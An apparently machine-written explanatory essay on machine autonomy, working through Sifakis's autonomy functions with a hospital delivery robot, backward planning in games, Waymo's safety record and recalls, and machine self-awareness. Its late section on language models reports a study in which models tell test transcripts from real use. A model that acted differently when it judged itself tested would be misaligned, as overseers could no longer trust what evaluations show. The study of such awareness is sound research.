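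The function's role changed along with its name. The 2023 paper illustrates the function with a self-driving car that uses stored maps to supplement what it perceives. A delivery robot could do that with a floor plan loaded at the factory, without learning anything, whereas the 2018 wording would have required it to adjust its behaviour.

The number of required functions also changed. In 2018, Sifakis wrote that an autonomous agent uses "at least one of the five functions". Harel and colleagues later required all five, carried out with little or no intervention from people or other systems. The chess robot meets the earlier condition but probably not the later one, because it isn't described as adjusting its goals or decision methods over time.

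It is less clear whether an agent's goals can change. In the 2019 slides, even the chess robot has dynamically changing goals, whereas in the 2023 paper, autonomous agents have fixed sets of goals and only humans have sets that change. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a change. A chess robot changes goals when it stops attacking the king and tries to win a pawn, but both goals may have been in its set from the start.

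The rest of the disagreement is real, because Sifakis and Harel have a goal manager that selects goals from a predefined set and a knowledge manager that can add new ones. Perhaps the 2023 paper describes agents that engineers can build, while the 2022 paper describes the agents they are aiming for. This reading fits Sifakis's 2018 description of creating and handling goals as "a grand challenge of autonomy".

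The biggest reorganisation came from work on telecommunication networks with engineers at Huawei. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with seven modules. It groups perception and reflection into a situation-awareness module, and goal management and planning into a decision-making module. Together these two modules produce *reactive behaviour*, the agent's response to its environment. Two new modules, self-awareness and choice-making, produce *proactive behaviour*, in which the agent detects a threat to its ability to do its job and selects a goal to deal with it. The other three modules handle people, other agents and stored knowledge.

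*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) reduces the seven modules to three, arranged around a knowledge base. Perception is its own module. The reactive module combines decision making with situation awareness, which now builds the predictive model. The proactive module combines choice making with self-awareness, which here means monitoring whether the agent is still fit to operate.

Over these eight years, the fifth function came to concern the agent more than its surroundings. In 2018, self-adaptation mainly monitored the environment for changes, so it would have dealt with the burst pipe. In the 2026 architecture, the reactive module deals with the pipe, and the proactive module acts only if something is wrong with the robot. In 2025, Sifakis and colleagues gave a self-driving car's low battery as an example of a problem people have to solve, but a year later it was Sifakis's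 main example of a problem the car solves itself.

### One cycle of the delivery robot

Suppose the hospital robot is carrying medicine along the main corridor when a visitor steps out of a side room. In the architecture Sifakis (2026) describes, the robot's knowledge base records the present as a *World* state, which covers what the robot has perceived around it, and a *Self* state, which covers its own hardware, software and knowledge. The knowledge base also contains the robot's *invariant* goals, such as never hitting anyone, and its *transient* goals, such as reaching the ward.

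The perception module receives the camera images and laser readings. It uses the knowledge base to determine what matters in a hospital corridor, so it picks out the visitor and ignores the posters on the wall. It also checks that the result is physically plausible. If the visitor seemed to be standing halfway up the wall, the module would correct the error or raise an alert. The module then records in the World state that a person is two metres ahead and walking from left to right.

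This change triggers the reactive module. Situation awareness determines how the visitor affects the robot's goals and which actions the robot can take, such as carrying on, slowing down or steering around. It then builds a predictive model, a branching set of possible futures. In one branch the robot carries on and the visitor crosses in time, while in another it carries on but the visitor stops to look at a phone.

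In decision making, the robot selects the goals that apply and looks for a plan that gets it to the ward without hitting the visitor. The plan must be within the robot's physical capabilities and follow the hospital's norms, which might include giving way to people. If several plans remain, the robot compares them using its *value system*, which weighs costs, benefits and risks. For example, braking hard might save a second but tip over the medicine. The robot carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, slowing down gently, and updates the World state. It then observes the visitor again to begin the next cycle.

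Sifakis and Harel suggest that safe driving might need a cycle of about a tenth of a second. At that rate, a four-minute trip takes 2,400 cycles, so the robot has to keep its goal of reaching the ward from one cycle to the next. Any goal it adds on the way has to be compatible with that one.

Meanwhile, the proactive module checks the robot's *operating conditions*, such as having enough charge. In an ordinary cycle they all hold, so the module adds nothing. If the battery were too low, self-awareness would assemble a set of candidate goals, called a *meta-goal*, which might include recharging at either of two stations. Choice making would pick one of these goals and pass it to the reactive module.

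The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast, automatic thinking *System 1* and slow, deliberate thinking *System 2*. *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (2025), which uses an earlier version of this architecture, likens the reactive part to System 1 and the proactive part to System 2. The comparison fits the 2026 version poorly, because the reactive module compares several possible futures before the robot slows down. Sifakis likens this step to a chess player thinking several moves ahead. The reactive module responds to the world and the proactive module to the robot's state, and either may need a lot of computation.

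### Are the functions independent?

The functions depend on each other, although Sifakis called them "orthogonal" in 2018 and Sifakis and Harel called them "mutually independent" in 2022. The 2018 design has a self-adaptation module that "supervises and coordinates all the other modules", so it depends on them. A planner needs a model, and the model will be wrong if perception mistakes a puddle for a shadow.

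The claim must therefore mean something weaker. Sifakis and colleagues explained in 2025 that the functions do not overlap, so engineers can leave out any that an agent doesn't need. The researchers themselves make proactive behaviour optional for simple network devices, because these have little computing power to spare and the system that manages them can behave proactively instead.

The hospital robot could work fairly well without some of the functions. If sensors in the ceiling sent it everybody's position as exact numbers, it could manage without perception. With only one goal, it would hardly need goal management. Without self-adaptation, it would keep the goals and settings its engineers gave it. But self-adaptation can't work alone, because it would have nothing to adapt. A robot without planning would have information about its position and goals but would not move unless an engineer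 supplied ready-made rules.

The claim that the functions don't overlap is harder to defend. The goal manager has to find goals that the robot can achieve together. Suppose a nurse needs a drug within five minutes, the main corridor is flooded, and the service corridor takes seven. The goals "arrive within five minutes" and "stay out of the water" conflict, but the robot can discover this only by looking for a route, which is the planner's job. Sifakis in effect conceded this in 2018 when he described goal management as choosing compatible goals for which the agent can generate a consistent plan.

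The functions also share some difficulties. A robot that can observe only part of its surroundings will have trouble building an accurate model through reflection. The same paper lists poor observation as a source of the uncertainty that self-adaptation has to handle, so a better camera would make both reflection and self-adaptation easier.

In the 2026 paper, Sifakis has decision making identify which goals apply in a self-driving car, but he gives that task to situation awareness in an agent that exchanges messages. An engineer could build a working agent either way, so the two functions do not have strictly separate jobs.

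People can still tell the functions apart, and a person can take over one while a machine performs the rest. For example, a porter could mark the flood on the robot's map and leave the robot to find a way round it. The functions are therefore independent enough for a profile of who performs each one.

### Can one function be enough?

A thermostat could use a camera and a neural network to count the people in a room, and a fixed rule to turn the heater on if anyone is there and the temperature is below 19 degrees. Finding people in an image is perception, so if one function is enough for autonomy, this thermostat is autonomous and an ordinary one isn't, even though both follow a rule that an engineer wrote out in full.

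Sifakis could reply that an autonomous agent must use at least one function, but that using one isn't enough to make it autonomous. His definition also requires the agent to achieve coordinated goals and adapt to variations. On this reading, "at least one" excludes only machines with none of the functions and doesn't define where autonomy begins. He could also say that one function gives a machine a little autonomy and five give it full autonomy. That fits his profile of levels better, but it would make the thermostat with the camera slightly autonomous.

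Requiring all five functions causes the opposite problem. A delivery robot that coped with floods and crowds for years without adjusting its goals or its ways of deciding would not be autonomous by the standard of Harel and colleagues. Sifakis and Harel say that automated systems such as thermostats and lifts need none of the functions and that autonomous behaviour results from combining all five, so a machine that uses two or three fits neither description.

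In 2018, Sifakis treated the chess player as a step on the way from automation to full autonomy. But in 2025, Sifakis and colleagues classed a chess-playing system as "technical", because mathematics can state exactly how its outputs should relate to its inputs. They described autonomous systems, in the most general sense, as non-technical systems, which have to interpret sensory or linguistic data. A chess player now falls outside the category, however well it plans, because its inputs are clear enough not to need this interpretation.

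In 2026, Sifakis seems to treat autonomy both as a strict list of required components and as a matter of degree. He writes that his architecture identifies the components "every autonomous agent must possess", but also that reactive behaviour is enough for simple tasks and only full autonomy requires proactive behaviour. He adds that an agent is more autonomous the richer its set of goals, which is a measure of what it can pursue rather than how many functions it has.

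Requiring a certain number of functions, whether one or five, treats them all as equally important, and these cases suggest that they aren't. The thermostat with the camera can perceive but not plan, and it only does what its rule prescribes. The chess player hardly needs perception, but it plans and finds moves that nobody gave it. If an autonomous system differs from an automated one in working out its own response, planning contributes more to autonomy than perception does.

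### Where the list comes from

In 2018 Sifakis compared five machines and identified what the more complicated ones needed. He also noted that the functions somewhat resemble types of awareness in the human mind. He did not derive the list from the definition of autonomy, which would have required showing that an agent lacking any one function could not meet that definition. Five months earlier he had organised the subject differently in *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), which refers to "three factors characterizing the degree of system autonomy".

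The choice of examples probably influenced the list of functions. None of the five machines has to discuss its work with human colleagues, and the original list has no separate function for this. Sifakis and colleagues added a module for it when they turned to networks that human engineers maintain. They also admit that nobody can prove the architecture complete. It can only be tested empirically, by showing that it is general enough to cover existing systems.

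The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that every autonomous agent must have these components. Sifakis says the trend towards such modular designs rests on the observations that agents need knowledge about a changing world and need to anticipate how their environment will behave so that they can plan. These are good reasons for an agent to have perception, an environment model and a planner, but they don't show that it needs separate functions for choosing goals or monitoring itself. A robot could do without both if it had only one goal and someone charged it every night.

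The *belief-desire-intention* model, which programmers have used for decades, divides an agent up differently, into what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. Sifakis points out that this model has no explicit place for perception and that its agents usually retrieve their plans from a library written in advance. His own architecture computes plans as the agent goes along, which helps when something unforeseen happens. But programmers have built working agents on both models, so neither is the only way to divide up an agent's functions.

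The Defense Science Board's 2016 definition includes some of the functions in Sifakis's 2018 list. Knowledge of the world and the situation corresponds to perception and reflection, and composing and selecting courses of action corresponds roughly to planning. Sifakis's list has no separate function for the self-knowledge that the Board requires. But the Board does not require learning, so its definition would include the robot that copes with floods for years and never changes, provided that the robot knew enough about its own condition.

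The Defense Science Board sorts the technologies behind autonomy into four categories: sense, think/decide, act and team. Sifakis doesn't include acting among his functions, because his planner's last step is to send commands to the motors, and his model had no module for teamwork until 2025. The Board also holds that autonomous function exists at the level of the system, not the component. If that is right, no single function could make the delivery robot autonomous, and engineers would have to judge what the functions achieve together.

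## What does planning toward a goal require, and is it enough?

A delivery robot can choose when to enter a corridor, but it can't control when a visitor steps out of a side room. Sifakis therefore describes planning as a game. The robot's moves are *controllable actions*, and the environment's moves, such as a lift stopping at the wrong floor, are *uncontrollable actions*. Engineers treat the lift as an opponent, even though it doesn't compete with the robot, because they want a plan that works whatever the lift does.

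To succeed, the robot must reach the ward without hitting anyone. Each goal is easy to achieve alone. The robot could avoid hitting people by staying at the loading dock, and it could often reach the ward sooner by ignoring them.

### Working backward from the target

Suppose the game has six positions. The robot starts at Dock, has to reach Target (the ward), and must never enter Bad (a collision).

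- From Dock, the robot can choose Corridor or Lift.
- From Corridor, the environment may send it to Target or, if a visitor steps out too close, to Bad.
- From Lift, the environment may send it to Target or to Hall, a lobby where the robot sometimes has to get out to make room for a patient's bed.
- From Hall, the robot can choose Target.

In 2018, Sifakis described what a planner looks for in such a game: a group of positions that leaves out Bad, that no uncontrollable action can force the robot to leave, and from which the robot can reach Target. One way to find the group is to start with Target and work backward, adding positions from which success is certain. A position where the robot moves joins the set if at least one of its actions leads into the set. A position where the environment moves joins only if every possible event leads into the set. If *W*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set after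 *k* rounds, then

*W*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *W*<sub>*k*</sub> ∪ {robot positions with some next position in *W*<sub>*k*</sub>} ∪ {environment positions with every next position in *W*<sub>*k*</sub>}

where ∪ combines sets and Bad can never join.

| Round | Position added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Target | It is the goal |
| 1 | Hall | The robot can choose Target |
| 2 | Lift | Both possible events lead to Target or Hall |
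| 3 | Dock | The robot can choose Lift |
| 4 | None | Corridor can still lead to Bad |

Corridor never joins, so the plan begins with Lift. If the lift opens at the ward, the robot has arrived. If the robot has to get out at Hall, it continues to Target. The number of the round in which a position joined is the most moves the robot can need from that position, so the trip takes at most three.

This result depends on which events the model includes. If the lift doors might stay shut indefinitely, Lift would have an event that leads back to Lift. Lift could then join the set only if it were already a member, so it would never join, and no plan could guarantee the delivery. Engineers would have to assume that the doors open eventually or settle for a weaker guarantee. The result also depends on what the robot controls. If the robot could operate a barrier that held visitors back while it passed,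 Corridor could no longer lead to Bad and would join the set in round 1. More generally, Sifakis notes that designers can simplify planning by carefully choosing what the agent can observe and control.

The method also ignores how likely each event is. It rejects Corridor even if a visitor steps out too close only once in a million trips. A planner that compared averages, like the robot that judged a fire door by its expected delay, might accept that risk to save a few minutes. The strict rule suits a goal that must never fail, but in a crowded hospital almost any movement carries some risk of touching someone, so it may leave the robot with no plan.

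### Why robots rarely compute a whole plan

A person can solve the six-position game with a pencil. But if the robot has three possible actions in each round and the environment has three possible responses, each round has nine possible outcomes. Five rounds then produce 9<sup>5</sup> = 59,049 paths, and ten produce about 3.5 billion. Sifakis and Harel thought safe driving might need rounds of a tenth of a second, in which case ten rounds would cover one second.

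Working backward avoids tracing every path, because many paths pass through the same position. But the number of positions also grows quickly. If engineers divide a hospital floor into 1,000 squares and place a robot and ten people on it, there are 1,000<sup>11</sup>, or 10<sup>33</sup>, possible arrangements, without counting differences in speed.

Robots therefore usually plan over a *finite horizon*, looking only a few rounds ahead. The robot plans again after each action, starting from what the visitor actually did, so an unlikely move by the visitor causes little trouble. Reaching the ward will often take more rounds than the plan covers, so the planner also needs a way to judge unfinished plans, such as by the distance still to go.

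A short planning horizon can be dangerous. Suppose a robot moves at one metre per second and needs one metre to stop, and a bed stands 1.2 metres ahead. A planner that looks half a second ahead finds no collision, because the robot will still be 0.7 metres from the bed, but by then it will be too close to stop. Sifakis suggests that looking a limited distance ahead may be enough for simple safety goals, but this holds only if the horizon covers the time needed to brake, or if every short plan has to end somewhere the robot can safely stay.

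### Plans prepared in advance

The plan libraries of belief-desire-intention agents save computation. An entry typically lists the event that triggers the plan, the conditions under which it applies, and the steps to take. For the event "medicine ready", one entry might apply when the lift is working and another when it isn't. The agent checks these conditions against its beliefs and commits to an entry, which becomes its intention. A step such as "get to the fourth floor" can itself be a goal with its own entry, so a small library can produce many different sequences of actions. If one entry fails, the agent can try another that fits, but if the corridor floods and no entry fits, it has nothing to try. Programmers can reduce this problem by storing only the outline of a plan and leaving a planner to fill in the details, which is one of the shortcuts Sifakis mentioned in 2018.

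Another approach is to work out a complete policy before the robot sets off. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, describe a simulated robot that crosses a 17-by-17 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns a reward of 2 for arriving and loses 1 each time it runs into a wall. An algorithm calculates the best action for every square in advance, so during the trip the robot only has to look up the action for the square it is on.

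In one version of the example, the robot moves in the direction it intends only 40 per cent of the time. The best policy then keeps steering it back to a square near the start, because it would probably hit a wall in the narrow gaps beyond. Each step of delay also reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The far corner is at least 32 moves away, so from the start the reward of 2 is worth only about 0.07, too little to justify the risk. When the robot moves as intended 90 per cent of the time and delay barely reduces the reward's value, it succeeds far more often.

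The policy that turns back is best for the rewards its designers chose, but it is a poor way to deliver medicine. Sifakis has a related objection to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards and penalties. The method improves the average result, so it can help an agent reach a destination, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will always obey safety rules, especially in situations missing from its training.

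### Is a planner autonomous?

Goodrich and colleagues collect several definitions of autonomy that a planner can meet. Under one, a robot can follow orders and still be autonomous if the orders let it choose which steps to take. Another requires that no other agent intervene in how the robot decides to pursue its goals. The backward search meets both, since nobody programmed it to take the lift. If the lift breaks down and somebody adds a ramp to the map, the same program will find the new route.

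The case against planning being enough for autonomy is that the designers supplied everything that determines the answer. They chose the goals, listed the actions and built the model. Given those six positions and the links between them, Lift is the only first move that guarantees success, so anyone who knew the rules could have predicted it.

Predictability seems a weak objection to calling the machine autonomous. A good porter with the same map and orders would also take the lift, and nobody would think the porter less autonomous for it. The porter didn't choose the destination either, so if being given a goal rules out autonomy, most people aren't autonomous at work. Whether a machine could form its own goals is a separate question.

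The objection about the model is more serious. A porter who finds water on the floor realises that the map is out of date, but a planner that can't represent water does not. Planning therefore seems enough for what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy, the choice of how to pursue a goal, only as long as the designers' model fits the circumstances, because planning can't repair a model that doesn't fit.

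### Acting without a plan

Planning may not be necessary either. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot can act competently with no explicit plan and no central model of the world. One of his robots had three control layers running at the same time. The lowest moved it away from anything close by, the next made it wander, and the third picked out a distant place and steered toward it, correcting course whenever the lowest layer pushed the robot aside. No part of the robot held a description of the room. Brooks advised using the world as its own model, since a robot that can look again has less need to remember or predict.

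Brooks also argued from evolution, which took far longer to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings than to get from those animals to human reasoning. He thought this suggested that moving and sensing are the harder part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.

Much of a delivery robot's work fits this picture. Getting out of a visitor's way takes quick reactions and very little foresight. The choice at Dock is different because the robot can't sense from there that Corridor may end in a collision. A robot without a planner could still turn toward the lift if an engineer had wired in that preference or training had produced it, but then the consequences would have shaped its behaviour before the trip began. Brooks's robots show that an agent doesn't always have to plan while it acts, but not that it can do without foresight when it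 can't sense the danger. A trained network may also plan internally even though nobody gave it a planner.

The definitions also differ on whether his robots were autonomous. Antsaklis would credit them with some autonomy because they found their way around rooms without help. The Defense Science Board probably wouldn't, because the robots never composed a course of action and chose it over others.

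### Robotaxis in moving traffic

In his 2026 paper, Sifakis calls prediction and planning the "Achilles' heel" of AI agents. He argues that these agents can plan only in static environments, where a plan is a sequence of actions. His main examples are language models that reason in steps before they answer. Such a model may explore many lines of thought, but nothing outside it responds while it does so. He thinks this is enough for planning a holiday, but not for selling a house while prices and buyers' intentions keep changing. He makes the same criticism of self-driving cars.

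Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides a test of this claim. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator. On the road, the software predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car, and a separate layer checks those paths. The system therefore learns in advance and also plans as it drives.

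Waymo has published figures for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a reduction of 81 per cent over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute's results for all crashes serious enough to report to the police ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

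Sifakis's claim is too broad, because city traffic is full of uncontrollable actions and software that could plan only for a static world could not have produced this record. He could reply that Waymo's system isn't purely a product of machine learning, since it uses explicit descriptions of objects and roads and checks its paths separately, much as he recommends. That is a fair description of the system, but the reply changes his claim from one about what AI agents can do to one about how engineers should build them.

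Sifakis has a stronger argument about guarantees. He wants safety-critical systems to fail about once in 100 million hours. Waymo's cars have about 0.01 crashes causing serious injury per million miles. If they average 20 miles per hour, that is roughly 20 such crashes in 100 million hours, including ones that other drivers caused, so they miss his standard. Human drivers miss it by much more, with 0.21 such crashes per million miles, or about 420 in the same number of hours at the same speed.

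### Why Waymo's cars left the freeway

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars have had more trouble. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the incidents. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The company restricted freeway driving, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway trips that summer.

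Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports further incidents in the autumn. Three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

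The recall report attributes the spring incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that doesn't recognise roadworks plans for a road that has none, like the delivery robot that can't represent water. A car with the wrong priorities may have an accurate model and still choose a bad plan. Neither explanation suggests that the software failed to search far enough ahead. Roadworks are also an ordinary part of driving, so nobody can excuse these failures as unforeseeable. Waymo filed the report in July, so the November incidents may have had other causes.

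Self-driving cars have faced a situation much like the flooded corridor. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo systems that might slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software detected something unusual but interpreted it incorrectly. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta after a car stopped in flood water (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026).

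In both recalls, people had to correct the software. The remedy for the construction zones included better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds when the car may be in such a zone. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one, so part of the solution was more human planning. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that because of such support "it is not autonomous driving" but highly automated driving. This seems too strict for the great majority of moments, when the car chooses its own path through traffic, but it is a reasonable description of the moments when the car gets stuck and a person works out what it should do.

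### When a language model's plan stops working

Language-model agents that use tools interact more with the world than Sifakis's examples do. A coding agent gets a result from every command, so it can revise its plan as it goes. Researchers have begun to test how well such agents cope with change. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) introduces 140 problems in which events during the work alter how long tasks take, which resources are available or which constraints apply. It describes these problems as the first benchmark to combine such events with language-model planning of tasks that can overlap.

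When an agent replans, the new plan may be no better than the old one, and even with a sensible plan the agent could still click the wrong button. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) therefore measures separately whether replanning brings an agent's plan closer to one that a person wrote and whether it helps the agent complete more tasks.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested adaptation more directly. They started with tasks that agents could already complete and identified the assumptions behind each successful attempt, such as where a tool was or how it behaved. They then changed the environment to make one of these assumptions false, kept the goal the same, and checked that the task still had a solution. The agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its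 cause and revise their strategy. Searching for longer would not help such an agent, because every new plan would rest on the same false assumption.

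## What is self-awareness in a machine, and how does it learn about new situations?

A delivery robot may cover less ground than its planner predicted because it is rolling through water or because its motor is failing. It should take another route if the floor is the problem, but call for repairs if the motor is, since every route would then be slow. To decide which to do, the robot needs knowledge of itself as well as of the corridor.

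*Functional self-awareness* is an agent's ability to model and monitor its own state, abilities and goals, and to use this information to make decisions. A robot has some of this ability if it measures the current in its motors, infers that one is weak and allows more time for a trip. This differs from consciousness, which is having experiences. A person with a sprained ankle walks carefully and also feels pain, but a robot driving carefully because of a weak motor doesn't show whether it feels anything. Engineers can test whether the robot uses what it knows about the motor by disconnecting the sensor and seeing whether its choices get worse, but there is no comparable agreed test for experience.

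### Awareness of the situation and of oneself

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots keep track of what is happening around them, gave the most widely used definition of *situation awareness*. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides it into perceiving the things in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A robot in a corridor might detect a shiny patch on the floor, recognise it as water across its route, and predict that the water will reach the lift before the robot does. An agent can fail at any of these levels. The Waymo cars that drove into standing water seem to have failed at comprehension.

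An agent can't fully understand its situation without knowing something about itself. Two centimetres of water may be harmless to a robot with large wheels but ruin one with motors close to the floor. *Situational knowledge*, an agent's knowledge of the present circumstances relevant to its goals, therefore includes part of its own state. Sifakis reasonably assigns situation awareness and self-awareness to separate modules, but both need the same facts about the robot's wheels and batteries.

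Language model researchers use the term "situational awareness" more broadly. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) applies it to a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as which model it is and whether it is being tested or used by the public.

### What engineers have required

Computer engineers first wanted self-knowledge in machines as a way to handle growing complexity. In 2001, Paul Horn of IBM warned that computer infrastructure was becoming so complex that it undermined the benefits of the technology. *Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems* (Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer, 2024) describes his proposed remedy, *autonomic computing*, in which computers manage themselves much as the nervous system keeps a person breathing without any thought. The first of Horn's eight requirements is that a system know its own components, current status, capacity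 and connections to other systems. Awareness of its context is a separate requirement. Later authors usually treat self-awareness as a minor ability that supports the main ones, which are a system's abilities to configure, heal, optimise and protect itself.

IBM's engineers turned this idea into a loop, which *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes. A manager program monitors a system, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at every step. A delivery robot with this loop would measure its charge, work out that it can't finish the trip, plan a stop at a charger and drive there. The robot doesn't have to learn anything about itself to do this, because its designers could supply a table of how far it can travel on each level of charge.

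In 2004, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a workshop on self-aware computer systems. Its report, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, describes *explicit self-awareness* as having a model of oneself in a form one can reason about and add new information to. *Self-monitoring* is less demanding, since a system can track and correct its own processes without storing statements about them. *Self-explanation* is the ability to recount and justify one's actions. Requiring explicit self-awareness partly determines how engineers build the system, because a neural network could adjust perfectly to a weak motor without containing anything like the statement "my left motor is weak".

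*Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (Lewis et al., 2015) adapts a psychologist's account of human self-knowledge into five levels of self-awareness. The examples in this table use the delivery robot.

| Level | What the system is aware of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Events acting on it now | The charge is low |
| Interaction | How its actions and those of others affect each other | When it brakes, the porter behind it has to stop |
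| Time | Past events and likely future ones | The battery drains faster than it did last month |
| Goal | Its own goals and constraints | The medicine is urgent, so charging has to wait |
| Meta | Its own awareness and how well it works | Its forecasts of charge have been wrong, so it checks more often |

A system can be aware of its goals without remembering much about the past, so not every machine develops the levels of self-awareness in order. The meta level is the most useful when conditions change, because a robot that tracks the quality of its own forecasts can detect that its model of the battery is no longer accurate.

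*The Notion of Self-Aware Computing* (Kounev, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) sets a stricter standard than IBM's loop. It defines a self-aware system as one that keeps learning models of itself and its environment, and reasons with them to act in line with higher-level goals, which may themselves change. A robot that corrects its designers' table of charges as its battery ages would meet the learning requirement, but one that relies on the original table would not. Miadowicz and colleagues found that definitions of autonomy also differ on learning, with some authors treating it as essential and others as valuable but optional.

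### Operating conditions

Sifakis bases self-awareness on *operating conditions*, the internal states an agent has to maintain in order to pursue its goals. For example, a hospital robot has to keep its battery charged to make deliveries. Sifakis distinguishes survival conditions, such as sufficient energy and memory; safety and security conditions, which concern faults and attacks; self-fulfilment conditions, which concern the agent's ability to learn and improve; and social recognition conditions, which concern whether other agents accept it as reliable.

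Designers can store in advance the set of goals that might restore a failed condition, or the agent may obtain the set from rules or machine learning. If the set is empty, the agent forms no intention to fix the problem. A stored set makes Sifakis's requirement easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low would meet it for that one condition, although its designers chose both the threshold and the remedy. The vacuum cleaner would not meet the definition of Kounev and colleagues, because it never learns anything about itself.

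The social conditions are harder to describe as self-awareness. In one of Sifakis's examples, a factory delivery robot with a faulty sensor leaves several packages in the wrong places, so the warehouse system, other robots and human supervisors stop trusting it. It could ask for a diagnostic check, offer to make test deliveries, or ask people to verify its work. But trust is a state of the other agents, so the robot would have to infer from its surroundings that it had lost their trust, for example because it was receiving fewer jobs. It would also need to know why. Only the diagnostic check is meant to find the cause, and a robot that made test deliveries without repairing its sensor would probably fail those too.

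### What language models know about themselves

A language model can answer questions about itself, but a correct answer may be weak evidence of self-awareness. A model that names its maker, for example, may only be repeating its training data. Researchers have therefore tested models on facts about themselves that the models were never given.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on economic decisions in which the target answer was always the riskier option. The training data never described the choices as risky. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as risk-seeking. It evidently had information about its own behaviour that no text had stated. But training may have strengthened a general tendency toward boldness that affected both its decisions and its choice of words, so the result doesn't show that the model had observed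 itself.

*Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests for a more direct link between a model's reports and its internal state. Lindsey found the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added this pattern artificially, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported a thought when Lindsey had added nothing. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't have identified it from the text and must have had some access to its own processing, although that access was unreliable.

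An agent deciding whether to accept a task needs to know its abilities more than its passing states. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. When failure carried a penalty, the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came from misjudging their own abilities. Similarly, a delivery robot that overestimates its range could compare routes correctly and still run out of charge halfway.

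Models can also know a good deal about their circumstances. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This ability is closer to Endsley's situation awareness than to self-awareness, and a model could have it while badly misjudging its own abilities. Newer models have overtaken those in all four experiments, so these 2025 scores don't set a limit on what such systems can know.

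### A robot that learned the shape of its body

Engineers usually give a robot a model of its own body. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), a robot instead worked out the model by experiment. The robot had four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two tilt sensors. Its software described its parts but not how they fitted together.

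The robot began with a random movement and recorded its sensor readings. It then searched for simulated bodies that would have produced the same readings. Several bodies usually fitted, so it looked for the movement on which their predictions differed most. It made that movement, revised the candidate bodies to fit the new readings as well, and repeated the process until it had made 16 movements. It then used the best simulated body to find a way of moving forward, and tried that method on its real body.

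Two comparison versions made the same number of movements and used about as much computing (roughly 250,000 simulations), but moved at random. The version that chose its own experiments was more likely to find the correct arrangement of parts, and its models were more accurate on average. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model of itself and found another way to move.

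This robot meets the central demand of Kounev and colleagues because it learned a model of itself and used it to decide how to move. However, the researchers limited the models it could learn by specifying the parts and allowing any arrangement of them in a plane. These models could represent a shortened leg, but not glue on the robot's feet. If somebody had put glue there, the robot might have found a body whose movements roughly matched the readings, but its model would not have included the glue.

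### Revising a probability

An agent can learn a lot without changing the list of things it considers possible. Suppose a delivery robot gives a probability of 0.1 to the main corridor's being blocked. A sensor in the corridor sounds an alarm 90 per cent of the time when the corridor is blocked, and 5 per cent of the time when it is clear. If the alarm sounds, the probability becomes

P(blocked | alarm) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

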